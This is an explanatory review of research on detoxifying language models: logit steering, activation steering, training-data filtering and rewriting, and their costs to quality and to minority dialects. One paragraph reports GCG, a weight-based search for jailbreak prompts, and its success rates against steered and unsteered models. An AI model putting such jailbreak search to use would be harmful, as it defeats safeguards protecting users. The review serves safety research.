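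In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues leave the main model's weights alone and add two helper models, one fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments. Before each new token, all three models give every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax normally turns the main model's scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. DExperts adjusts the scores first:

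P(next token) = softmax[ z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻) ]

Here z is the main model's score for a token, z⁺ the non-toxic helper's, z⁻ the toxic helper's, and α the steering strength. Steering raises a token's score if the non-toxic helper scores it higher than the toxic helper does.

Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is" and the vocabulary has only three words, "friendly", "gay" and "stupid". The main model scores them 2, 1 and 2. The non-toxic helper gives 2, 0 and 0, and the toxic helper 1, 1 and 2, so the differences are 1, −1 and −2. The probabilities then depend on α as follows:

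| Strength α | friendly | gay | stupid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| 1 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

"Gay" is not an insult in this sentence, but the toxic helper learned from comments that often used it as one. When the probability of the real insult has dropped to 4.5%, the harmless word has lost more than two thirds of its probability. At a strength of 2, the model would almost always write "friendly", regardless of who the neighbour was. A larger α multiplies every difference between the two helpers, including those unrelated to toxicity.

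### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, the internal state. To find a direction for activation steering, researchers run the model on toxic and non-toxic texts, average the internal states for each set at some layer, and subtract the toxic average from the non-toxic one. (A model that saw toxic text in pretraining may have a cleaner direction to find.) While the model writes, they add the result to its state:

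new state = old state + α × direction

The later layers then carry on from the new state.

A strong push causes trouble because it moves harmless tokens as far as toxic ones. Suppose the state for non-toxic text usually sits near +2 along this direction, and an answer contains one token at −3, which is about to lead to an insult, and a harmless token at +2. A push of 5 moves the first token to +2 but also moves the harmless one to +7, a position the later layers may never have had to handle during training. A push of 2 would do less harm to the second token but would leave the first at −1.

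Toxic and non-toxic texts also differ in anger, formality and subject, so the subtraction produces a direction that mixes these differences with toxicity. Skifstad and colleagues, whose steering method is described below, assume that the directions for different features are nearly perpendicular, so that moving along one barely affects the others. They acknowledge that this assumption holds only approximately.

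### The cost of detoxification in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured these side effects in unusual detail. Their main model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three interventions:

- They trained new models after deleting every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. This left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
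- They let the model write up to four continuations and had a separate classifier pick the first one with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, they used the least toxic.
- They applied PPLM, an early steering method in which a small classifier reads the model's internal state and supplies the direction of the push, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictions.

All three worked by the automatic measure. The figures below are toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations:

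| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Filter on the output | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The strictest data filter made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. On the least toxic documents, which Perspective scored below 0.1, loss rose from 2.30 to 2.47, raising perplexity from 10.0 to 11.8. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52 and perplexity from 13.7 to 33.8. The researchers partly wanted this larger rise, since a detoxified model should assign lower probability to insults, but the rise on harmless text is harder to justify.

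Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model of 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this decline may have occurred because the filtered model learned from only 22% of the documents, although Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the models had overfitted the smaller collections.

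Human raters noticed very little of this. They judged whether each continuation was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with its prompt. Every intervention was within 1 percentage point of the standard model on comprehensibility, 4 on grammar and 1 on consistency. A short continuation can read well even when the model has become much worse at predicting text.

### Text by and about minority groups

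Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, both losses rose, but the loss for women rose more. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest to predict before filtering, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, yet their loss increased the most. Weaknesses the model already had therefore can't be the only explanation for the uneven damage.

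Filtering did widen an existing gap between dialects. Before filtering, the model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English, probably because only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English. Perspective too often flags African-American English as toxic, so a filter built on its scores would tend to delete the little text from which the model could have learned the dialect.

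In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) similarly found that several detoxification methods made models worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minority identities. They blamed the methods' datasets, where such language often appears in text labeled toxic, so a model learns to avoid the language as well as the abuse. This also happens to the word "gay" in the DExperts example.

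The same bias distorts the toxicity scores. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model's automatically scored toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters, who judged 100 samples for each, found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who trusted the automatic scores would have kept detoxifying the model's responses to African-American English, even though people did not find them more toxic than its responses to White-aligned English.

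### False alarms after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to check the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. People judged most of those from strongly detoxified models harmless, so a high score was no longer a reliable sign of toxicity. The interventions did make the output less toxic on average, according to people as well as Perspective.

This would happen even with an unbiased classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 200 of a model's 1,000 continuations are toxic, the classifier flags 160 of them and 16 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags are right. If detoxification reduces the number of toxic continuations to five, the classifier flags four of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only one in six flags is right.

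Bias in the automatic score then affects which harmless texts still score as toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could mostly teach a model to stop mentioning gay people. Human judgment is also imperfect, as the raters agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

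In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues fine-tuned models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters on non-toxic text that language models had generated. Given the same pretraining data, the large models were about as toxic as the small ones and harder to detoxify. For the largest models, training only small added layers gave a better balance between toxicity and perplexity than changing all the weights.

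All of these models only continued text, but today's assistants have been trained much further. The sizes of the effects may have changed, so the findings are best read as a list of things that can go wrong.

### Fine-tuning in one language and testing in another

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, tested whether detoxifying a model in one language also detoxifies it in others. They fine-tuned four multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in a single language, then had them complete toxic and neutral sentences in several languages. Before fine-tuning, one of the models, Aya Expanse 8B, had an average toxicity of 23.1 out of 100 on the toxic sentences. Training on Spanish lowered this to 12.6, and training on German lowered it to 13.7. Training on English raised it slightly, to 25.0, and training on Hindi or Chinese raised it to more than 31.

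On neutral sentences, training on any of the languages made the same model *more* toxic on average. Its average toxicity rose from 10.5 to 11.7 after training on Spanish and to 23.7 after training on Chinese. Beniwal and colleagues describe this as harm to the model's general knowledge, but they measured toxicity and perplexity and didn't ask the models any factual questions. They also trained on the 300 sentences as many as 20 times and had no control group trained on unrelated text, so the damage could instead come from forgetting.

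Another model, mT5-large, became less toxic by 14 to 15 points whichever language it trained on. This could mean that the detoxification transferred very well between languages, or that the model became worse at continuing sentences. The second explanation has some support, since Beniwal and colleagues report that the model's perplexity worsened.

### Detoxification at test time

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* alters the numbers that represent the prompt, rather than the model's weights or word probabilities. The method nudges those numbers in several random directions, generates a continuation for each, and uses a classifier to score each one for toxicity. From the scores it estimates which direction lowers toxicity, takes a small step that way, and repeats until the continuation scores below 0.5. The changes are small enough that the altered numbers still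 correspond to the same words.

The experiments compare this method with several others on GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 especially provocative prompts and three continuations for each. A larger GPT-2 model measured the perplexity of the continuations. RAD, one of the rivals, uses a reward model to raise or lower the probability of each candidate word, with a strength setting β:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
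|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.6% | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| Adjusting the prompt's representation | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

RAD produces a typical trade-off curve, while DExperts changes little on either measure. The models in this test nearly always chose their most probable next word, which may have hidden the effect of adjusting probabilities. The paper explains the failure of a related method, SASA, this way.

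The new method's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the method keeps trying until Perspective scores its text below 0.5, and the table counts texts that Perspective scores above 0.5. The average maximum score is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the method roughly equals RAD at β = 75, and its perplexity is lower (5.53 versus 6.25). It also kept its lead at comparable perplexity when a different classifier, Detoxify, scored the text. However, it is slower, taking about nine seconds per continuation compared with one for RAD.

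### Removing a toxic subspace

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove part of the model's internal state instead of adding to it. They collected toxic continuations from each model and deleted one word at a time to see which deletions lowered the toxicity score most. For those words, they calculated which changes to the model's last internal state would most affect each word's probability. A few directions accounted for most of these changes, and together they form the "toxic subspace". As the model writes, the method subtracts a fraction β of the part of the state that lies in this subspace, leaving any state with no such part unchanged.

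On Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 50.4% to 31.4%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 19%, from 7.71 to 9.19. On a fine-tuned version of the same model, toxicity fell from 39.3% to 25.9% and perplexity rose 36%. GPT-2 Medium barely changed on either measure. The paper concludes that toxicity fell without an increase in perplexity, but its own results show increases on both Mistral models.

But average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge barely changed, from 69.6% to 70.0% on Mistral-7B. The two results are compatible because in those tests the model mostly chooses among a few listed answers, and the right answer can remain the most probable of them even when the probabilities of thousands of other words change.

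On Mistral-7B, perplexity stayed close to its original level until the steering strength β reached about 0.7, then rose sharply, so Singh and colleagues settled on 0.5. They got better results by intervening more strongly only when a classifier predicted a toxic continuation. That version lowered toxicity further, to 28.6%, and raised perplexity less, to 8.58. Much of the damage from the original version therefore came from altering non-toxic text.

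### Steering by optimal control

Skifstad and colleagues pursue the same economy with a tool from engineering, the linear quadratic regulator, which works out how to keep a system near a target with as little force as possible. They treat the model's layers as successive moments in time and approximate each layer by a linear function. This lets them predict how a push at one layer will carry through to the later ones. They then choose pushes that minimise a total cost, which adds up the remaining distances from the target and the sizes of the pushes. In simplified form:

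push at a layer = (target − current position) × gain × direction

The gain is a matrix that they calculate once, in advance. The term in brackets shrinks the push as the state approaches the target, so a state already at the target gets no push.

Skifstad and colleagues summarise the result as a roughly 30-fold to over 50-fold cut in toxic outputs, but the figures for the four models in their main results work out at 17-fold to 43-fold. The largest cut was on Llama-3-8B, from 5.14% of continuations to 0.12%, and the smallest was on Qwen2.5-32B, from 3.72% to 0.22%. In a run of 1,000 continuations, 0.12% is about one, so one more toxic continuation would halve the ratio. The reduction is still large, and the best-known competing methods mostly achieved smaller ones.

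They also gave the steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All four scored within about a point of their original results. The perplexity of their generated text, as measured by another model, rose by 37% for the small Gemma-2-2B but by only 3% for Qwen2.5-32B.

The same paper reports large gains on TruthfulQA, but they come from a separate experiment that steered the models towards truthfulness, so they don't show whether the detoxified models are truthful. Steering towards truthfulness also did more damage. On Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the product of the truthful and informative rates from 55.3% to 84.7% but lowered MMLU from 82.8% to 75.4%. The damage evidently depends on the trait being steered as well as the method.

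### Pushing every token or only some

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a method can remove toxicity and ruin a model at the same time, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B standing instructions to insult and demean people, then tried to steer it back to civility. On a scale where 100 is entirely non-toxic, the model scored 19.6 under the hostile instructions and 89.2 under civil ones.

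They compared uniform steering, which adds the same push to every token, with two selective methods. Both selective methods measure each token's position along the non-toxic direction and change only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. One method moves those tokens to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary. In the earlier example, with the boundary at 0 and the target at +2, the token at −3 would move to +2 under the first method and +3 under the second, while the harmless token would stay at +2 under both.

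All three methods restored most of the civility, with scores of 85.0 for uniform steering, 83.1 for the fixed target and 79.0 for the mirror. Herbster and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary requests with AlpacaEval, using the unsteered model's answers as the reference, so a length-controlled win rate of 50% means no loss. Across all the strengths they tried, the fixed-target method scored 44–51% and the mirror method 49–53%. Uniform steering scored 37% at its weakest setting, 6% at the strength that produced the score of 85.0, and 1% at the next strength up.

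The civility scores and the win rates come from different layers, 26 and 29, so they don't describe exactly the same intervention, but a three-layer difference probably doesn't explain a fall from 50% to 6%. On 42 provocative prompts, a judge model rated the coherence of the uniformly steered answers at 90.5 out of 100, only three points below the civil baseline. A developer who had tested only those prompts would have concluded that uniform steering was safe to use.

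Selective steering can also harm performance on ordinary tasks. When the same researchers steered Llama towards honesty, the fixed-target method lowered its MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%. Ordinary exam text fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the method changed tokens that needed no correction. This didn't happen on Qwen3.6-27B. Researchers therefore need to test each steered model on ordinary tasks to find out whether the boundary suits it.

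### What perplexity can and cannot show about quality

Researchers use "perplexity" for two different tests. Welbl et al. and Singh et al. measured how well the altered model predicts human-written text, which can detect lost knowledge of language. *Test-Time Detoxification* and Skifstad et al. used a second model to measure how predictable the altered model's output is, which mainly detects garbled output. Figures from either test can be compared between papers only if the texts, the scoring model and the way of dividing words into tokens are the same.

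Output can also be predictable because it is repetitive. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the original model gets stuck repeating "I'm not sure what to do." In another, the detoxified model repeats "I'm a writer." A sentence becomes very easy to predict once it has appeared twice, so text like this can get an excellent perplexity score. Skifstad and colleagues therefore also measure how varied the word sequences are.

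Their results for Gemma-2-2B show how misleading perplexity can be when it is the only measure of quality. Activation Addition is an older steering method that adds a fixed direction:

| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% |
| Activation Addition | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% |
| Optimal control | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% |

Activation Addition does less damage than optimal control when measured by perplexity, but it cut the model's MMLU score by about a third, while optimal control barely lowered it. Herbster and colleagues found something similar when they steered Llama towards compassion. Text from uniform steering had its lowest perplexity under the unsteered model near the strength they chose as best, but steering at that strength lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

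A large rise is more informative than a small one. If perplexity on harmless human text jumps, as it did when Singh and colleagues raised β above 0.7, something has broken. Small rises, though, can conceal a serious loss. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that reject some of a model's output. If a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most:

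maximum rise in loss = −(1/n) × ln ε

Suppose a badly biased filter accepts only one in a hundred texts about women but accepts all other texts. For a 100-token text, the loss per token can rise by at most ln(100) ÷ 100, or about 0.046, which would raise perplexity by less than 5%. But the model would have almost stopped writing about women. To detect that, a researcher would have to generate a large sample of text and count how often women appear.

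## Does removing toxic text from the training data weaken a model?

The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried made their model much worse at predicting text, but it also deleted 78% of the documents, so the damage could come from losing toxic text in particular or from having less text overall. A developer could make up for a shortage by adding more clean text, but that wouldn't help if the model learns things from toxic pages that it doesn't learn from clean ones, such as slang or how to recognise an insult.

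Most leading laboratories still do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

### Filters of increasing strictness

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. For the toxicity experiments they scored the documents in C4 with Perspective and deleted those above a threshold. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way and tested it on about 30 sets of questions, on subjects from biomedicine to common sense. The scores below are relative to a model that learned from all of C4:

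| Documents deleted | Share of the text left | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity *below* 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Scores fell as the filter got stricter. The gain of 0.2 from the lightest filter is probably noise, because the 28 models covered so many settings that there was only about one model per setting, and a second training run would give a slightly different score. The strictest filter lowered scores most on questions about web text (−4.4) and Wikipedia (−3.8), and hardly at all on academic questions (−0.3).

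The last row of the table shows an inverse filter, which deletes the *least* toxic documents. It improved the average score and produced the models that were best at recognising toxic text on every dataset Longpre and colleagues tried. Ordinary toxicity filters made models worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use them to moderate a forum.

Part of the explanation may be that toxic documents are often well written. In C4, the documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the others, and a separate classifier rated their quality higher. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile, another large collection, because novels contain swearing and sex. When Longpre and colleagues removed the books, which made up 7% of the text, the average score fell by 2.7 and the model wrote less toxic text. The classifier's ratings are an imperfect measure of quality,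 because it learned to favour text that resembles books and Wikipedia.

Filters also delete a lot of text that people would keep. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four published filters (Perspective wasn't among them) on web sentences that mention someone's gender or region of origin. Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This probably overstates the error rate on ordinary web pages, since every sentence mentioned an identity and the researchers picked many on which the automatic systems disagreed. But the errors fell unevenly. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual words that C4's creators used caught 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A model trained on the filtered text therefore learns from less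 text about transgender people, whatever the effect on its average exam score.

### Less text, or less toxic text?

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have fallen simply because the models had less training data. They didn't train a control model on randomly reduced text, but their experiments with *quality* filters are a rough substitute. Deleting the worst-rated 27% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2, and deleting the best-rated 27% lowered it by 3.1. The toxicity filter that deleted 24% lowered it by 2.0. These three models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, but their scores differed by as much as 4.3, so the effect of removing a quarter of C4 depends on which quarter is removed. This doesn't show that the toxicity itself was useful, because the toxic quarter also contained the longer and better-written documents.

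Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran the missing control on a very small scale. A BabyLM is a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The researchers used two classifiers to find toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the text, and trained models on three altered versions:

- With all the toxic sentences deleted, the model performed slightly worse.
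- With an equal number of harmless sentences deleted instead, it performed worse by the same amount.
- With the toxic sentences rewritten politely by Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, it performed slightly better.

So the loss in this experiment came from having less text. Deleting toxic sentences also greatly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over unstereotyped ones, more than deleting harmless sentences did. The gain from rewriting is harder to interpret, since Llama probably improved the grammar as well as making the text less toxic. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama also introduced its own style and biases, because training on the rewritten text reduced stereotyping surprisingly little.

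The two sets of results are compatible. The BabyLM tests measure grammar and very simple knowledge of the world, and an abusive sentence probably teaches about as much grammar as a polite one. Longpre and colleagues deleted up to 39% of the text and tested their models on factual questions. A deleted novel or an angry page about politics might be harder to replace for that purpose. The BabyLM model also fills in missing words, like the older model BERT, and doesn't write answers. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising ideas and then testing those ideas on larger models.

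### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, reversed the experiment by keeping the clean text constant and adding toxic text. They argue that hardly anyone uses a raw model any more, so what matters is how toxic a model is after developers have steered it or trained it further. They also argue that a model that has seen a lot of toxic text may represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier to correct.

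The argument depends on an idea called *superposition*. A model's internal state has far fewer dimensions than there are features to represent, so unrelated features have to share them and their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of feature i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other features j

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them.

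Suppose a model has to fit toxicity, sport and cookery into two dimensions. If it spaces the three lines evenly, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5, and pushing the state by 5 along the toxicity direction also shifts it by 2.5 along the sport direction. If toxicity points to 90° and the other two features to 10° and −10°, the entanglement of toxicity is only 0.17, and the same push shifts sport by about 0.9. Steering now does less damage to what the model writes about sport. The price is that sport and cookery have an entanglement of 0.94 with each other. With N features in M dimensions, there is a limit to how low the highest entanglement can be:

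highest entanglement ≥ √[ (N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M) ]

For three features in two dimensions the limit is 0.5, which the even spacing achieves.

To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny models on sequences from three artificial generators. Each generator used the same four symbols, so the models had 12 features to represent in a four-dimensional internal state. When one generator supplied less data than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on carefully filtered text, with few toxic examples, will have toxicity entangled with other features, and steering the model away from toxicity will disturb those features too.

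### The 4chan experiment

For their main test, Li and colleagues trained models with the one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B design. The clean text came from C4 and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained two models on each mixture.

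They then looked for toxicity inside the models with *probes*, simple linear classifiers that use one part of a model's internal state to predict whether a text is toxic. They trained one for every attention head on 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had labelled. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, a small but statistically clear difference (p = 0.0002). The first model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters because the steering method acts only on the 30 best heads. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 11 toxic ones in the model trained with 4chan text and 6 in the other.

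The probe result is weaker evidence than the toy experiment might suggest, because a probe measures how well a model separates toxic from harmless text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other features. Li and colleagues measured this overlap, called entanglement, only in the toy models, so that part of the explanation is still a hypothesis for Olmo.

The results after steering don't depend on the explanation. The researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, scored the output with Perspective from 0 to 100, and measured loss on ordinary web text:

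| Training text and intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
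| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score fell to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, and its loss rose to 2.88. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 14 and 18. So after steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model and had better quality.

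On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two models rank in the opposite order, with the model trained on toxic data scoring 20.1 and the clean one 13.3. It is fairer to compare models with nearly equal losses, such as the clean model with strong steering (2.88) and the 10% model with medium steering (2.85). In that comparison, the toxic data still helps a great deal on ToxiGen, where the clean model scores 19.8 and the 10% model 8.2, but it gives no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, where they score 13.3 and 14.3. With gentler steering, the toxic data gives a small advantage on RealToxicityPrompts too, since the 10% model reaches a score of about 20 at a loss of 2.65 and the clean model at 2.72.

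One possible reason for the disagreement is that the probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, so the steering may work better on ToxiGen's statements about minority groups than on the mixed web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. 4chan posts also contain a lot of abuse aimed at these groups.

Steering can still make a model trained on toxic data worse at predicting text. Strong steering lowered the 10% model's scores to 2.6 and 7.1, but it also raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3.

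Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10%. It increased again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues expect that developers will have to find the best share by experiment, and they don't recommend 10% as a general rule.

### Does the benefit extend beyond steering?

Two other methods that start from the training text did reasonably well in the same experiments. Both keep toxic passages but label them, either with a toxicity score or with a sentence such as "This is a toxic post", and later prompt the model with the non-toxic label. The sentence version scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, but its 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts was hardly better than the untouched clean model's score. Its loss was 2.73.

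Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on general instruction data and, separately, applied DPO. With fine-tuning, 10% toxic data lowered the final ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6. With DPO the effect was much larger:

| Share of toxic data | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
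| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

This may be the best evidence in the paper, because the benefit appears on both tests at almost the same loss, and DPO is closer than steering to how developers usually finish training an assistant. The effect is also surprisingly large. DPO lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score by 1.5 points for the clean model and 33 points for the 10% model. I'd want to see someone replicate that before basing a training run on it.

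The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that uses access to a model's weights to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point gap between the models is only 15 prompts, so it could be due to chance, and steering at this strength nearly doubled the perplexity.

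A more basic problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. It consists of short, informal exchanges full of slang, while C4 is mostly ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues didn't train a model with the same amount of harmless forum text, so some of the benefit could come from conversation or variety rather than toxicity. They did compare the models' general ability at the same number of training tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no toxic data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average on eight easier tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 51–52%. A moderate amount of 4chan text therefore did no visible harm to these models, but there is little sign that it made them more capable.

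### Deleting words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tested a different kind of deletion and got a result that seems to contradict Li and colleagues. They wanted models without medical knowledge, which served as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge such as how to make weapons. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some were trained without the documents that a classifier flagged as medical. Others were trained on those documents, but with each medical token replaced by a blank marker.

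Blanking out tokens removed medical knowledge more effectively than deleting documents. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens using 1/7,000 of the training compute. Matching the largest model trained with deleted documents took about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, blanking out tokens also did less damage to knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. Scores on other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably fall.

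Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. That is not what we would expect if a model had to know a subject to handle it properly. The models trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

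Their explanation is that medicine and toxicity pose different problems. A model that has never seen the word "catheter" can learn to refuse whenever an unfamiliar word appears. A model can seldom recognize toxic text this way. Even if it was trained only on polite text, it knows the word "pig" from articles about farming, so it needs examples to learn when the word is an insult. In support, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. On this account, removing all the toxic text could make a model harder to correct even though removing all the medical text doesn't.

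Developers may still be able to avoid deleting whole documents over a few bad sentences. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each token in the training text contributes to a model's toxicity, then suppresses the influence of the worst tokens during training. Toxicity was up to ten times lower than with unfiltered training, and up to three times lower than with methods such as DPO. A much smaller model can do the estimating, which reduces the computation needed.

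### Rewriting toxic passages

Rewriting toxic text instead of removing it should avoid a shortage of training data. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, aiming to keep any facts they contained. The rewritten messages got lower toxicity scores from Perspective than conversations the same model had generated from scratch.

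*Detoxification for LLM* goes further and trains models on the result. Its method, HSPD, asks one language model to rewrite a hateful text without changing its meaning, while a small second model, trained on hate speech, helps it avoid toxic words. Before each token, the method compares the two models' probabilities and computes a strength α between 0 and 1, which is larger when they disagree more. It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most:

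new score = old score − α × |toxic model's score|

Tokens outside this group keep their old scores. The method produces several rewrites in this way and keeps the one with the best combined result for politeness and closeness to the original:

result = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

With λ at 0.5, as in the main experiments, a rewrite with toxicity 0.10 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.85. A rewrite with toxicity 0.30 and similarity 0.95 scores 0.825, so the method keeps the less toxic one.

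The researchers fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten texts. The table compares each with its original version, using ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of groups that the rewritten texts covered:

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
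| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell by two thirds or more, which was more than with any rival method on these prompts. It also fell sharply on prompts about people with disabilities, a category missing from the rewritten texts. MMLU fell by one to four points. The quality of the writing fell more. Perplexity more than doubled for two of the models, and the variety of word pairs in the output fell by 40% or more for all four. Repetition usually lowers perplexity, so it is a bad sign that perplexity rose while the output became more repetitive.

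It is less clear how much of this is due to the rewriting, because no model was fine-tuned on an equal amount of neutral text for comparison. A version of GPT2-XL fine-tuned on text rewritten with a plain request, without the toxic helper model, offers a partial comparison. Its MMLU score had already fallen to 31.1%, so most of the one-point loss seems to come from fine-tuning on rewritten text of any kind. But its toxicity probability was still 0.48, so the helper model was responsible for most of the detoxification.

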